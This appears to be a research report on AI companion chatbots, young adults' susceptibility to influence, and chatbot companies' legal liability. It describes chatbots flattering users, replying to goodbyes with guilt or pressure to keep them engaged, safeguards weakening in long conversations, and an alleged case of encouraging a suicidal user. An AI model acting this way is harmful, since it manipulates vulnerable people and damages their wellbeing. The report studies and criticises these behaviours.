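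The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics. After a month, those who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have hurt them, because they were about the same as 1,506 other people who talked to the chatbot only once, while those who discussed politics were slightly better off than that group. This second comparison is weaker evidence, however, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

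### A year of use

Longer studies usually can't use random assignment, since few people would let a researcher decide how often they talk to a companion for a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Heavy users tended to remain so, and continued heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing. The association was tiny. Someone whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average at the start had wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower through the link with continued heavy use.

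Spending less time with other people in person appeared to explain most of the link. But the follow-up figures for chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all came from the same survey, so the order of events is unclear. The same pattern would appear if people became depressed, stopped seeing friends and then turned to a chatbot. In addition, nearly two thirds of the original users did not complete the second survey.

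Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, the researchers found evidence only for the reverse, that people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more. Folk told 404 Media that the effects on the single question were small and about equal in both directions.

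### Chatbots built for therapy

A therapy bot follows methods from an established treatment, whereas a companion chatbot mainly provides company. The best-known therapy bot is Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College trained on evidence-based psychotherapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) compared Therabot with a waiting list among 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

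These percentages compare users with themselves before treatment. People on the waiting list also improved, by roughly half as much for depression, so Therabot did not cause the whole 51%, but its effect was still large. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists access at any time and place among the likely reasons for Therabot's success. Critics of companion chatbots worry about the same feature, which suggests that what a chatbot does with the user's time matters more than its availability. The Dartmouth researchers warned that such systems can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

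*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* reports a newer trial in young adults comparing a conversational AI with group therapy and a waiting list. Among people who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 56.5% of the AI group fell below the cutoff by the end, compared with 10.4% in group therapy. For depression, the shares were 46.5% and 26.4%. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week trial in distressed university students, where anxiety was also lower with the AI than with group therapy. This may be the same trial.

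*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports benefits from a six-week test of the wellbeing app Flourish with 486 American undergraduates. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, so independent replication would be useful.

Comparing a therapy bot directly with a general assistant would be more useful still. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) did this in a pilot study, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, which divided 185 adults between a therapy bot, ChatGPT and no chatbot. With about 60 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed smaller advantages.

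Companies that sell companion chatbots cannot use results from structured therapy bots as evidence for their own products. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review from July 2026, describes the short-term evidence for structured therapy bots as stronger but specific to those bots. It describes the evidence that companions reduce loneliness as emerging or preliminary.

### Asking a chatbot for mental-health advice

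Many young people ask for this kind of help without using a therapy bot. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, published in JAMA Network Open. They asked whether respondents had sought advice or help from generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Snapchat's My AI, when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Overall, 13.1% had, as had 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21. Only 147 respondents were in that age group, so the margin of error is at least 7 percentage points either way. The team found a similar share in a later survey with 322 respondents of that age.

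Of those who had sought advice, 92.7% found it somewhat or very helpful. This figure covers users aged 12 to 21, and McBain and colleagues did not report young adults separately. In the later survey, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, the total was almost the same, but only 25.0% of users called the advice very helpful, while 66.7% called it somewhat helpful. Ratings did not differ significantly by age.

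A high rating is weak evidence that the advice worked. The researchers suggest that users may be responding to flattery, and the Canadian students felt better after a conversation without becoming less lonely. Lack of other help is also not the only reason people turn to chatbots. In the later survey, 27.7% of those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had also asked a chatbot, a higher share than among all respondents.

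### What the trials can show about age

Neither of the four-week trials reported its main effects separately for people aged 18 to 25. In an exploratory analysis, Fang and colleagues found that older participants were slightly more likely to become emotionally dependent. Kirk and colleagues found that younger people were more likely to have used AI for companionship before the trial. They also repeated their analyses adjusting for age, which accounts for chance age differences between the groups but does not test whether the chatbot affects young people differently.

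Even if Kirk and colleagues had analysed young adults separately, the estimate would have been imprecise. People aged 18 to 25 are roughly one in eight British adults, so a representative sample of 2,028 would include about 250. With an eighth of the participants, the confidence interval for emotional health would be almost three times as wide, extending about 0.14 standard deviations in either direction. The trial could then miss an effect in this age group nearly three times as large as any that the full sample failed to rule out.

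The trials among students show how some young adults respond, but they had no older group for comparison. A month-long trial of people with an average age of 40 cannot establish that a product is safe for students or that students are especially fragile. Neither four-week trial included anyone under 18, so they provide no direct evidence about late adolescents. Stanford Social Innovation Review reported De Freitas's view that chatbots aimed at the loneliest groups, including young men in their teens and twenties, would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

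### How an average can hide severe harm

Suppose researchers give a companion chatbot to 1,000 people and compare them with 1,000 people who don't get one, using a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100. With the chatbot, 970 people gain 1 point each. The other 30 become absorbed in it, stop seeing their friends and lose 30 points each. The gains total 970 points and the losses 900, so the average change is (970 − 900) / 1,000 = 0.07 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone could easily produce a difference of more than a point between the groups. The researchers would correctly report no average effect, even though 3% of the chatbot's users had declined seriously.

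Researchers could catch this by counting how many people in each group got much worse. If 50 people in the comparison group lost at least 15 points for ordinary reasons and 80 people in the chatbot group did, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Counting does not help with much rarer harms. If a chatbot badly hurts 1 user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of including nobody who is badly hurt. Among a billion users, the same rate would mean 100,000 people badly hurt.

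Kirk and colleagues looked at individuals as well as averages, and found that 23% of participants in their trial became sadder about ending their conversations while liking the chatbot less. One additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional matters. The researchers call the pattern "dependency", but they counted any rise in sadness combined with any fall in liking, however small. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The figures are therefore better understood as an early warning than as a count of people harmed.

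Other studies suggest who might be in the vulnerable minority. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Fang and colleagues found more emotional dependence among participants who had used companion chatbots before or who placed more trust in ChatGPT. These are correlations, so they don't establish whether companions deepen loneliness or lonely people are more likely to seek them out. Companies can take more care with isolated users before that question is settled.

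Trials may also miss the heaviest use. The heaviest ChatGPT user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, whereas Zane Shamblin described using AI apps for most of his waking hours.

### Sycophancy

Chatbots can become sycophantic because companies train models partly on people's ratings of individual replies, and people tend to like agreement. This is a particular problem in personal advice, where the chatbot usually gets only one side of a quarrel. If it agrees with the user, the user may become more certain of being right and less inclined to apologise.

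In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattering AI advice on about 1,600 people. Participants who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the flattering model more highly and trusted it more. The experiments measured participants' intentions shortly after the advice, so they do not show whether it damaged any relationships.

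Companies can also produce sycophancy by accident. When Kirk and colleagues ran a standard sycophancy test on their model, the average score rose from 36.9% in the coldest version to 88.6% in the warmest. Those two versions were more extreme than any the participants used, but the score rose steadily between them. A company that makes a companion friendlier therefore has reason to check whether it also tells users what they want to hear more often.

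### Memory

A chatbot's stored notes can make the user feel known, but they could also carry a delusion or a hopeless mood from one conversation into the next.

Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot with summaries of earlier conversations and the other half a chatbot that started afresh every day. Participants rated how well the chatbot seemed to remember them at 83.6 out of 100 with the summaries and 33.0 without. Memory made no difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or to their emotional and social health, but it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100, and AI in general seem slightly more conscious, by 4.5.

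Some of what people attribute to a chatbot's memory seems to come from its warmth. Even without any summaries, participants rated the warm versions 13 points higher than the cold ones for remembering them. The trial is reassuring about a month of short conversations, but it did not test what happens when a chatbot can draw on two years of what someone has confided.

### Claims of feeling

If a chatbot says it is lonely or has missed the user, the user may feel responsible for it. Fang and colleagues note that emotional dependence on Replika often involves believing that the chatbot has needs the user must meet.

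In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used warm versions of the chatbot rated it 14 points closer to "friend" on a 100-point scale from "tool" to "friend", and rated AI 11 points higher for seeming conscious. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth and fell when the chatbot became very effusive, perhaps because people found it false. The typical model released in 2025 was already about halfway between neutral and that peak.

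The steering vector changed the chatbot's humour, personality and claims to have feelings together, so the trial cannot show which of them made people attached. A cleaner test would remove the claims to have feelings and leave the humour and personality unchanged.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared three weeks of using a companion chatbot with three weeks of playing word games and found no overall effect on people's social lives. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported a greater effect on their relationships with other people. This effect need not be harmful, but it suggests that the same chatbot can affect users differently depending on how human they think it is.

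### Messages that discourage leaving

A chatbot can prolong a conversation by answering a goodbye with a reproach or a hint that it has something more to say. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, responded to goodbyes. A GPT model played the user, exchanging a few messages with the chatbot before saying something like "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones by hand into six tactics. Some replies implied that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and some ignored the goodbye.

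Roughly two in five replies used at least one of these tactics. Flourish, the wellbeing app, used none, so a chatbot can evidently be friendly without them. In follow-up experiments with American adults, manipulative replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times, and curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did. People who receive a neutral reply send very little afterwards, so even a fourteenfold increase may amount to only a few messages. The experiments did not test whether being delayed every night harms anyone. It is unclear whether companies asked for this behaviour or the models learned it from fiction, but a company can test for it and remove it either way.

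Making the chatbot cold is not a good remedy. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could say goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

At the start of a conversation, the company's instructions make up much of the text the model continues. After several hundred messages, most of that text is the conversation itself, so a chatbot that has repeatedly agreed with the user is likely to keep agreeing. An early mention of suicide may also drop out of the text when the conversation grows too long for the model to process at once.

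OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That October it reported that its newer GPT-5 models remained more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, but this figure comes from the company's own testing.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) is part of a newer line of research that assesses companions over a series of messages instead of a single reply. An independent test could place the same disclosure of suicidal thoughts after 5 messages and after 300, and have clinicians rate the replies without knowing which conversation each came from. Tests with simulated users can explore conversations that would be unethical to stage with a person in crisis, but they measure only what the chatbot writes, not how it affects the reader.

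The trials with real people provide little evidence about this problem because the conversations in them usually lasted only minutes. Shamblin's last conversation went on for hours, according to his parents' complaint.

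## Are people of 16 to 25 easier to influence than older adults?

The chatbot trials do not show whether young adults respond differently from older people, so the belief that they are easier to influence rests mostly on developmental psychology, much of which predates the chatbots. In that research, susceptibility can mean giving way to friends, judging badly when upset or changing opinions easily. It can also mean a risk of mental illness, which someone can have without being suggestible. Young people differ from older adults in all these respects, but by different amounts and until different ages.

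### Giving way to friends

Resistance to friends' influence grows quickly in the mid-teens and then levels off. Steinberg and Monahan, in *Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence* (2007), pooled interviews with 3,676 Americans aged 10 to 30. Participants read ten pairs of statements and chose the one in each pair that described them better. One pair contrasted people who go along with their friends to keep them happy with people who refuse even if it upsets their friends. Scores ran from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning more resistance.

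The average was 2.91 at age 14, 3.02 at 16, 3.23 at 18 and 3.32 among people aged 23 to 30. No two ages between 18 and 30 differed significantly. The gap between 16 and 18 was about 0.4 standard deviations, and the gap between 18 and the oldest group was less than 0.2. More than half the participants came from courts, jails or detention centres, but volunteers from ordinary neighbourhoods showed the same pattern.

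A questionnaire records how people see themselves, which may not be how they act. Steinberg and Monahan had one check of whether the two matched. Teenagers made legal decisions, such as whether to confess to the police, and were then told that their friends advised the opposite. Those with higher resistance scores were only slightly less likely to change their minds, and the correlation (−0.08) was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

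Peer influence seems to last longer in experiments that observe how people behave in company. In *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (2005), Gardner and Steinberg randomly assigned 306 people to make risky decisions alone or with two others of their own age. Company doubled risky behaviour among 13- to 16-year-olds and raised it by half among undergraduates aged 18 to 22. It had no effect on the adults, a group that started at 24. But their average age was 37, according to *The Teenage Brain*, a later review from the same laboratory, so the experiment shows little about people in their mid-twenties.

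Other experiments disagree about young adults. The review *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* describes a simulated driving game in which adolescents ran more risks when peers were watching, but neither of two adult groups did. What the peers do may explain some of the disagreement. In *Analogue Study of Peer Influence on Risk-Taking Behavior in Older Adolescents* (2013), Reynolds, MacPherson and colleagues tested 183 people aged 18 to 20, first alone and then either alone again, with peers present or with peers who encouraged them. Reynolds, whose dissertation describes the same experiment, found that encouragement increased risk-taking but the mere presence of peers did not. The experiment had no older group, so 40-year-olds might respond to encouragement in the same way.

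### Judgement under emotion

People often turn to a chatbot when they are upset, so it matters whether emotion impairs young adults' self-control more than older people's. Cohen, Breiner and colleagues, in *When Is an Adolescent an Adult?* (2016), tested this in a brain scanner with 110 healthy people aged 13 to 25. Faces appeared on a screen for half a second each. In one round, for example, participants had to press a button for calm faces and hold back for fearful ones. The background colour signalled whether they might hear an unpleasant noise, might win up to $100 or could expect neither.

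While waiting for the noise, participants aged 18 to 21 were 0.66 standard deviations less accurate with the calm faces than those aged 22 to 25. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 were 1.24 standard deviations less accurate than the oldest group. When participants expected neither noise nor money, the gap between the two older groups was 0.38, which could easily be chance with about 35 people in each.

Cohen and colleagues concluded that negative emotion still disrupts self-control in early adulthood. The 18-to-21-year-olds did clearly worse with fearful faces even when no noise was coming, which supports this conclusion. But gaps of 0.66 and 0.38 are not very different in groups this small. The 18-to-21-year-olds may have been slightly less accurate throughout, with the threat making the difference just large enough to detect. A burst of noise is also a much milder upset than a breakup.

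In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues studied 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They distinguished cognitive capacity, the ability to reason in calm conditions, from psychosocial maturity, roughly the ability to restrain oneself in emotional or social situations. Cognitive capacity reached adult levels at about 16, but psychosocial maturity did so only after 18. They call the interval between the two ages a "maturity gap".

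This could explain how a 17-year-old can compare two universities sensibly in the afternoon and send an ex-boyfriend a rash message at midnight. But the study compared people of different ages at a single time, so differences between generations could account for part of the pattern. The study is also not fully independent of the other evidence, because Laurence Steinberg is an author of all four main studies of peers and emotion described so far.

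### Changing one's mind

The impressionable years hypothesis in political science holds that people's basic attitudes are easy to change in late adolescence and early adulthood and become much more stable soon afterwards. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested it in 1989 with American election surveys that had questioned the same people several times, using a statistical model to separate real changes of opinion from careless or inconsistent answers. This and similar studies found that attitudes were least stable among people aged 18 to 25 and more stable at all later ages, according to Visser and Krosnick's *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (1998).

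A person's attitudes can be unstable without that person being easy to persuade. Someone who leaves home, starts a job and meets new people at 19 has more occasions to reconsider than someone who has lived in the same street for 20 years. Visser and Krosnick therefore gave everyone the same reason to reconsider. In a telephone survey, 1,511 American adults said whether the United States should use its military in an imaginary conflict. The interviewer then asked respondents whether they would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite, and 46% said they would.

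Younger respondents were more likely to say they would change their minds. A curve fitted to the results implies that an 18-year-old was about 12 percentage points more likely to say so than a 45-year-old, and about 4 points more likely than a 25-year-old. The evidence for the curve is weak, however, and a straight line fitted to the same data puts the gap between 18 and 45 at about 5 points. All these figures are based on respondents' predictions, not on whether they actually changed their minds.

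Across three such studies, Visser and Krosnick found that people's attitudes were easier to change in early and late adulthood than in middle age. Middle-aged people also felt more certain of their attitudes and thought they knew more about the issues. If certainty and knowledge protect people from influence, young adults should be most open to it on subjects they have only begun to think about.

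*Opening "Openness to Change"*, a study of how Americans responded to the Watergate scandal, also supports the hypothesis after controlling for exposure to the events. But the pattern does not apply to every attitude. Henry and Sears (2009) found that symbolic racism, a form of racial prejudice expressed through political opinions, was largely settled by voting age. All of this research concerns politics, so it may not apply to what a person believes about their girlfriend, their parents or themselves.

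### The age at which mental illness begins

The clearest difference between young adults and older people is in the onset of mental illness. Solmi, Radua and colleagues, in *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide* (2021), combined 192 studies of 708,561 people who had a mental disorder. They estimated that 34.6% of people with any disorder developed it before 14, 48.4% before 18 and 62.5% before 25. Only 14.1% of first onsets fall in the seven years from 18 to 24, but the total includes conditions such as autism and childhood phobias, and several of the disorders that matter most in the chatbot cases begin later. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows when each group of disorders starts.

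| Disorder | Before 18 | 18 to 24 | 25 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia and other primary psychotic disorders | 12.3% | 35.5% | 52.2% |
| Mood disorders, including depression and bipolar disorder | 11.5% | 23.0% | 65.5% |
| Eating disorders | 48.1% | 34.3% | 17.6% |
| Substance use and addictive disorders | 15.2% | 33.6% | 51.2% |
| Anxiety disorders | 51.8% | 21.5% | 26.7% |

More than a third of people who develop a psychotic disorder do so in those seven years, and onset is most common at about 20. Bipolar disorder, the diagnosis Darian DeCruise received, has its earliest peak at about 19, although half of all cases begin after 33.

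These are shares of the people who become ill, not of all young adults. If 1% of the population developed a psychotic disorder at some point in life, about 0.36% of all people would first become ill between 18 and 24. In a service with 10 million users in that age range, about 5,000 would fall ill for the first time every year, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Most would have no diagnosis to mention, and some would not realise that anything was wrong.

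The ages are approximate because in 150 of the 192 studies, researchers surveyed people only once and relied on their memory of when their symptoms had started. Based on these figures, a company with many users aged about 20 should expect some of them to be in a first episode of psychosis or mania, when agreement from a chatbot could be particularly harmful. The figures do not show that a chatbot can cause any of these illnesses.

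### Emerging adulthood

In 2000 the psychologist Jeffrey Jensen Arnett proposed that the years from 18 to 25 form a separate stage of life, which he called emerging adulthood. People of this age in industrialised countries have mostly left the dependence of childhood but have not yet settled into a career, marriage or parenthood. They move house often, try out relationships and jobs, and tend to feel neither adolescent nor fully adult.

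The idea is also used well outside psychology. *Facial transplantation in emerging adulthood* (2026), a clinical paper, applies it to whether a young adult should have a face transplant. Critics object that Arnett was describing students from comfortable families. The psychologists Leo Hendry and Marion Kloep pointed out that many people of 18 to 25 already work full time or care for children. They argued that a period that depends on wealth and culture is not a stage of human development. The sociologist James Côté called the theory a "dangerous myth", partly because it can make low wages and insecure work look like a natural phase.

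These criticisms count against the idea of a biological stage, but they do little to undermine the description of many young people's circumstances. A student who has just moved to a new city may have nobody nearby who knows her well enough to tell her when a chatbot is wrong. A 45-year-old who has just divorced and moved could be in the same position. If circumstances make people vulnerable, age is only a rough guide to who is vulnerable.

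### Does the brain mature at 25?

People often argue that young adults need protection because the brain is not fully developed until 25. The brain does keep changing after 18. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* describes a brain-scanning study of 103 people aged 5 to 32, which found that connections between brain regions were still maturing in adulthood. The prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that helps people plan and restrain themselves, is among the last parts to mature.

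Development has no particular milestone at 25, though, and the age at which it seems to finish depends on what researchers measure and whom they study. Cognitive capacity levelled off at about 16 in Icenogle and colleagues' study. *Temporal Course of Interference Control from Early to Late Young Adulthood* cites many studies in which the brain matured until around 28, while *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* puts the peak of cognitive ability in the thirties or later. Most studies of cognitive development treat everyone from 18 to 30 as one adult group, so they could not detect a change at 25. A study whose oldest participants are 25, such as Cohen and colleagues' experiment, cannot show whether development stops at that age.

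The data that do cover these years show gradual change. Cohen and colleagues plotted self-control under threat against exact age from 13 to 25, and a straight line fitted almost as well as a curve.

Individuals also differ much more than the group averages do. If the scores in that experiment followed a normal bell curve, a randomly chosen person aged 18 to 21 would have outperformed a randomly chosen person aged 22 to 25 about 32% of the time. On Steinberg and Monahan's questionnaire, a randomly chosen 16-year-old would report more resistance to friends than a randomly chosen person aged 23 to 30 about 35% of the time.

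Watching what a 20-year-old does would be a better way to judge their impulse control than scanning their brain. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex was linked to poorer self-control under threat, but it explained only about 5% of the differences between people once the researchers took age into account.

### Is a chatbot more like a friend or an adviser?

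None of these experiments on peers and emotion involved a chatbot, and how well their results apply to chatbots depends partly on what users think the chatbot is. Steinberg and Monahan describe one explanation for peer pressure, that teenagers go along with friends because they fear rejection. A chatbot cannot leave someone out of a party or gossip about them at school, so much of this pressure should be missing.

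But a chatbot can encourage a user as a friend would, and encouragement is what increased risk-taking among the 18-to-20-year-olds in Reynolds and colleagues' experiment. It also does not need to be physically present, since the review of decision-making studies reports that simulated peers can produce the peer effect in late adolescents. However, participants in such experiments usually think the peer is a real person, whereas most chatbot users know that the chatbot is not.

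According to the same review, the peer effect disappears when a slightly older adult joins the group. A chatbot's persona might therefore matter as much as the model behind it. A model playing Mara, the art student who writes in slang and cheers the user on, could have a different effect from the same model playing a level-headed older cousin. Researchers could easily test this by changing only the persona prompt.

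Many people treat a chatbot as an adviser, as Sam Nelson seems to have done, and the evidence on this kind of influence gives less reason to single out the young. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, 563 people rated the risk of various situations, saw ratings that supposedly came from adults or teenagers, and then rated the risk again. Influence declined with age overall, but young adults moved further towards the adults' ratings than towards the teenagers'. Older adults did too, but the difference was only borderline significant. In a partial replication with 590 people, *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception*, influence declined between late childhood and late adolescence, which fits the levelling off at about 18 in Steinberg and Monahan's questionnaire.

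In *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts* (2014), Haddad, Harrison and colleagues had 40 adolescents aged 11 to 18 and 28 adults aged 20 to 38 gamble after receiving online advice from fictitious peers. Both groups tended to follow advice to take the riskiest gambles, but the adults did so more, which suggests that younger people aren't always easier to influence. The adolescents tended to ignore advice to play those gambles safe. With so few participants, these results could be due to chance. If they hold up, a chatbot's warning might work less well on a 17-year-old than on a 30-year-old, which would matter for safeguards that consist mainly of warnings.

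Research on trust in chatbots has mostly involved children and teenagers. The Chinese middle-school students in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) trusted chatbots highly for schoolwork but tended to avoid emotional conversations with them. One student said that when unsure of an answer, they would abandon it if the chatbot gave a different one. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students aged 10 to 13 trusted chatbots they had built more than the chatbots' quality justified, while the trust of those aged 14 to 18 was more conditional. The two groups had different lessons and settings, so age may not explain the difference. If it does, the study suggests that late adolescents are already more discriminating than younger children, but it doesn't show what happens after 18.

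### What experiments with AI show about age

Recent experiments show that AI can persuade adults in general. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), ordinary people recruited online shifted their conversation partners' attitudes by 4.7 percentage points on average, and AI shifted attitudes by 8.2 points more. AI also outperformed the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament by 5.6 points. However, the experiment compared persuaders and was not designed to compare listeners of different ages.

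*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models, conversation designs and subjects of discussion to explain why AI was more persuasive in some studies than in others. Differences between models were not significant. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) notes that researchers still do not know enough about who is susceptible. It examines whether cognitive functioning predicts how older adults respond when a model challenges their moral judgements.

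Middle-aged people can also conform to a chatbot that plays a peer. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 Japanese adults whose average age was 42. One chatbot tried to persuade the participant while a second, named Yuu, acted as another listener and raised objections. When Yuu was persuaded, participants tended to be persuaded too. Few of them can have been under 25, so this kind of conformity is clearly not confined to the young, though it could still be stronger among them.

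Evidence on attachment is more limited. In an exploratory analysis, Fang and colleagues found that older participants became slightly more dependent, which does not support the idea that young people become attached most easily.

Young adults could still make up a large share of the people whom chatbots influence, because more of them use chatbots for support. Pew's figures are 20% of adults aged 18 to 29 and 4% of those aged 50 to 64. If 1 in 100 of these users became dependent, whatever their age, there would be 20 dependent users among 10,000 of the younger adults and 4 among 10,000 of the older ones. If the younger users were also one and a half times as susceptible, the 20 would become 30, but most of the gap would still come from the difference in use.

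A direct test would measure how much the same chatbot changed the decisions of people aged 17, 20, 24 and 40, both when they were calm and when they were upset. It would need several hundred people in each group to detect differences as small as those found in the developmental studies.

### What the evidence supports at each age

There is good reason to expect 16- and 17-year-olds to be easier to influence than adults, at least by friends and when they are emotional. Their resistance to peers is still growing, and their self-restraint lags behind their reasoning. When calm, they reason almost as well as adults, so they may handle a chatbot well for homework or choosing a course but still be easily led in a late-night conversation about a quarrel. It is not known how much of their susceptibility to peers carries over to software.

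The evidence that people aged 18 to 21 are easier to influence than older adults is mixed. They rate themselves about as resistant to their friends' influence as older adults do, but encouragement from peers increases their risk-taking, and one small experiment found that they had weaker self-control under threat than people aged 22 to 25. Their political attitudes are also less settled than those of middle-aged people. The risk of a first episode of psychosis or mania is a stronger reason for concern than any of these findings, because the evidence for it comes from much larger samples and the concern applies whether or not young adults are suggestible.

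There is little evidence that people aged 22 to 25 are more easily influenced by friends or emotion than older adults. Cohen and colleagues used this group as their standard for adult performance, and few studies have compared it with people in their thirties. Attitudes may still be somewhat easier to change at these ages than in middle age. Psychotic and mood disorders can also begin at these ages, though for many people they begin well after 25.

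## Can a company be held liable when the user was an adult?

An adult user, or the family of one who has died, can sue a chatbot company on the same main grounds as the parents of a child, which are negligence and strict product liability. Strict product liability makes a company liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. When the user was 23 instead of 16, the company has better arguments on some points and worse ones on others. No American court appears to have reached a final judgment in such a case, so the best guides are a few early rulings and older cases about people and institutions.

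### Duty and foreseeable harm

Most of the known lawsuits over ChatGPT are in California, where a statute makes people responsible for injuries that result from their own lack of ordinary care. But a person generally has no legal duty to protect someone else from an existing danger unless the two have a special relationship, such as that of a guide and a client. A hiker who sees a stranger heading for a cliff edge, for example, generally has no duty to shout a warning.

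Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and drew him away from his family, which would mean that OpenAI created the danger or added to it. OpenAI could answer that he was already suicidal and that ChatGPT at most failed to save him. His parents would then need to show a special relationship. Whether OpenAI contributed to the danger probably matters more to their case than his age does.

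Age has more effect on foreseeability. A company can expect a 16-year-old to be immature before he sends a message. With a 23-year-old like Shamblin, the plaintiffs have to show that the company should have expected some adults to come to harm in this way, or that the user's own messages revealed the danger. OpenAI wrote in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o that users might come to rely on the model emotionally. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, but it published that figure three months after Shamblin died, so the estimate is weaker evidence of what the company knew in time. His parents say his messages did reveal the danger, because he told ChatGPT repeatedly, for hours, that he intended to kill himself.

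The most detailed ruling on duty so far came in a case about a child. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of her claims to proceed. Conway found no authority for Garcia's argument that the company had the kind of control over Setzer that a hospital has over a patient. But under Florida law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm and can control it has a duty to reduce the risk or protect people from it. Conway reasoned that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing Character.AI to the public. That reasoning does not depend on Setzer's age, so the family of a 23-year-old could make the same argument in Florida, although courts elsewhere need not accept it.

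### What universities owe their students

Courts have already considered what institutions owe to young people who are legally adults. In 2009, a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had been having delusions about his classmates, stabbed Katherine Rosen in a chemistry laboratory. Rosen survived and sued the university. In *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that universities have a special relationship with their students and must take reasonable care to protect them from foreseeable violence in class. The court acknowledged that the students were adults, but reasoned that many were still learning to live as adults and depended on the university for a safe environment.

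In 2018, the highest court in Massachusetts decided *Nguyen v. MIT*, a case about a 25-year-old doctoral student who died by suicide. The court held that a university must take reasonable measures if it actually knows that a student has attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before, or has stated a plan or intention to die by suicide. Those measures might include arranging care or, if the student refuses it, telling an emergency contact. Knowing only that a student has suicidal thoughts does not create this duty. MIT won because Nguyen's earlier attempts had taken place well before he enrolled and he had not told the university of any plan.

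Shamblin allegedly made the kind of statement to ChatGPT that Nguyen never made to MIT. But the Massachusetts rule requires actual knowledge, and in Nguyen's case the people who might have had it were professors and administrators. A company's software may flag a conversation that no employee reads. If courts ignored these flags, a company could avoid a duty by making sure that nobody read the conversations. But treating every flag as knowledge could give a company with a billion users a duty in more than a million conversations a week, some of them flagged by mistake.

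The analogy is also weak because a chatbot company may have less control than a university. A university runs the laboratory, employs counsellors and can send someone to a student's room, whereas a chatbot company may have only a user's email address. The company does control what its chatbot writes, so the university cases support a duty to respond carefully in the conversation more strongly than a duty to send help. Those cases also concern institutions that failed to prevent harm from another source, while the plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases say the product was part of the cause.

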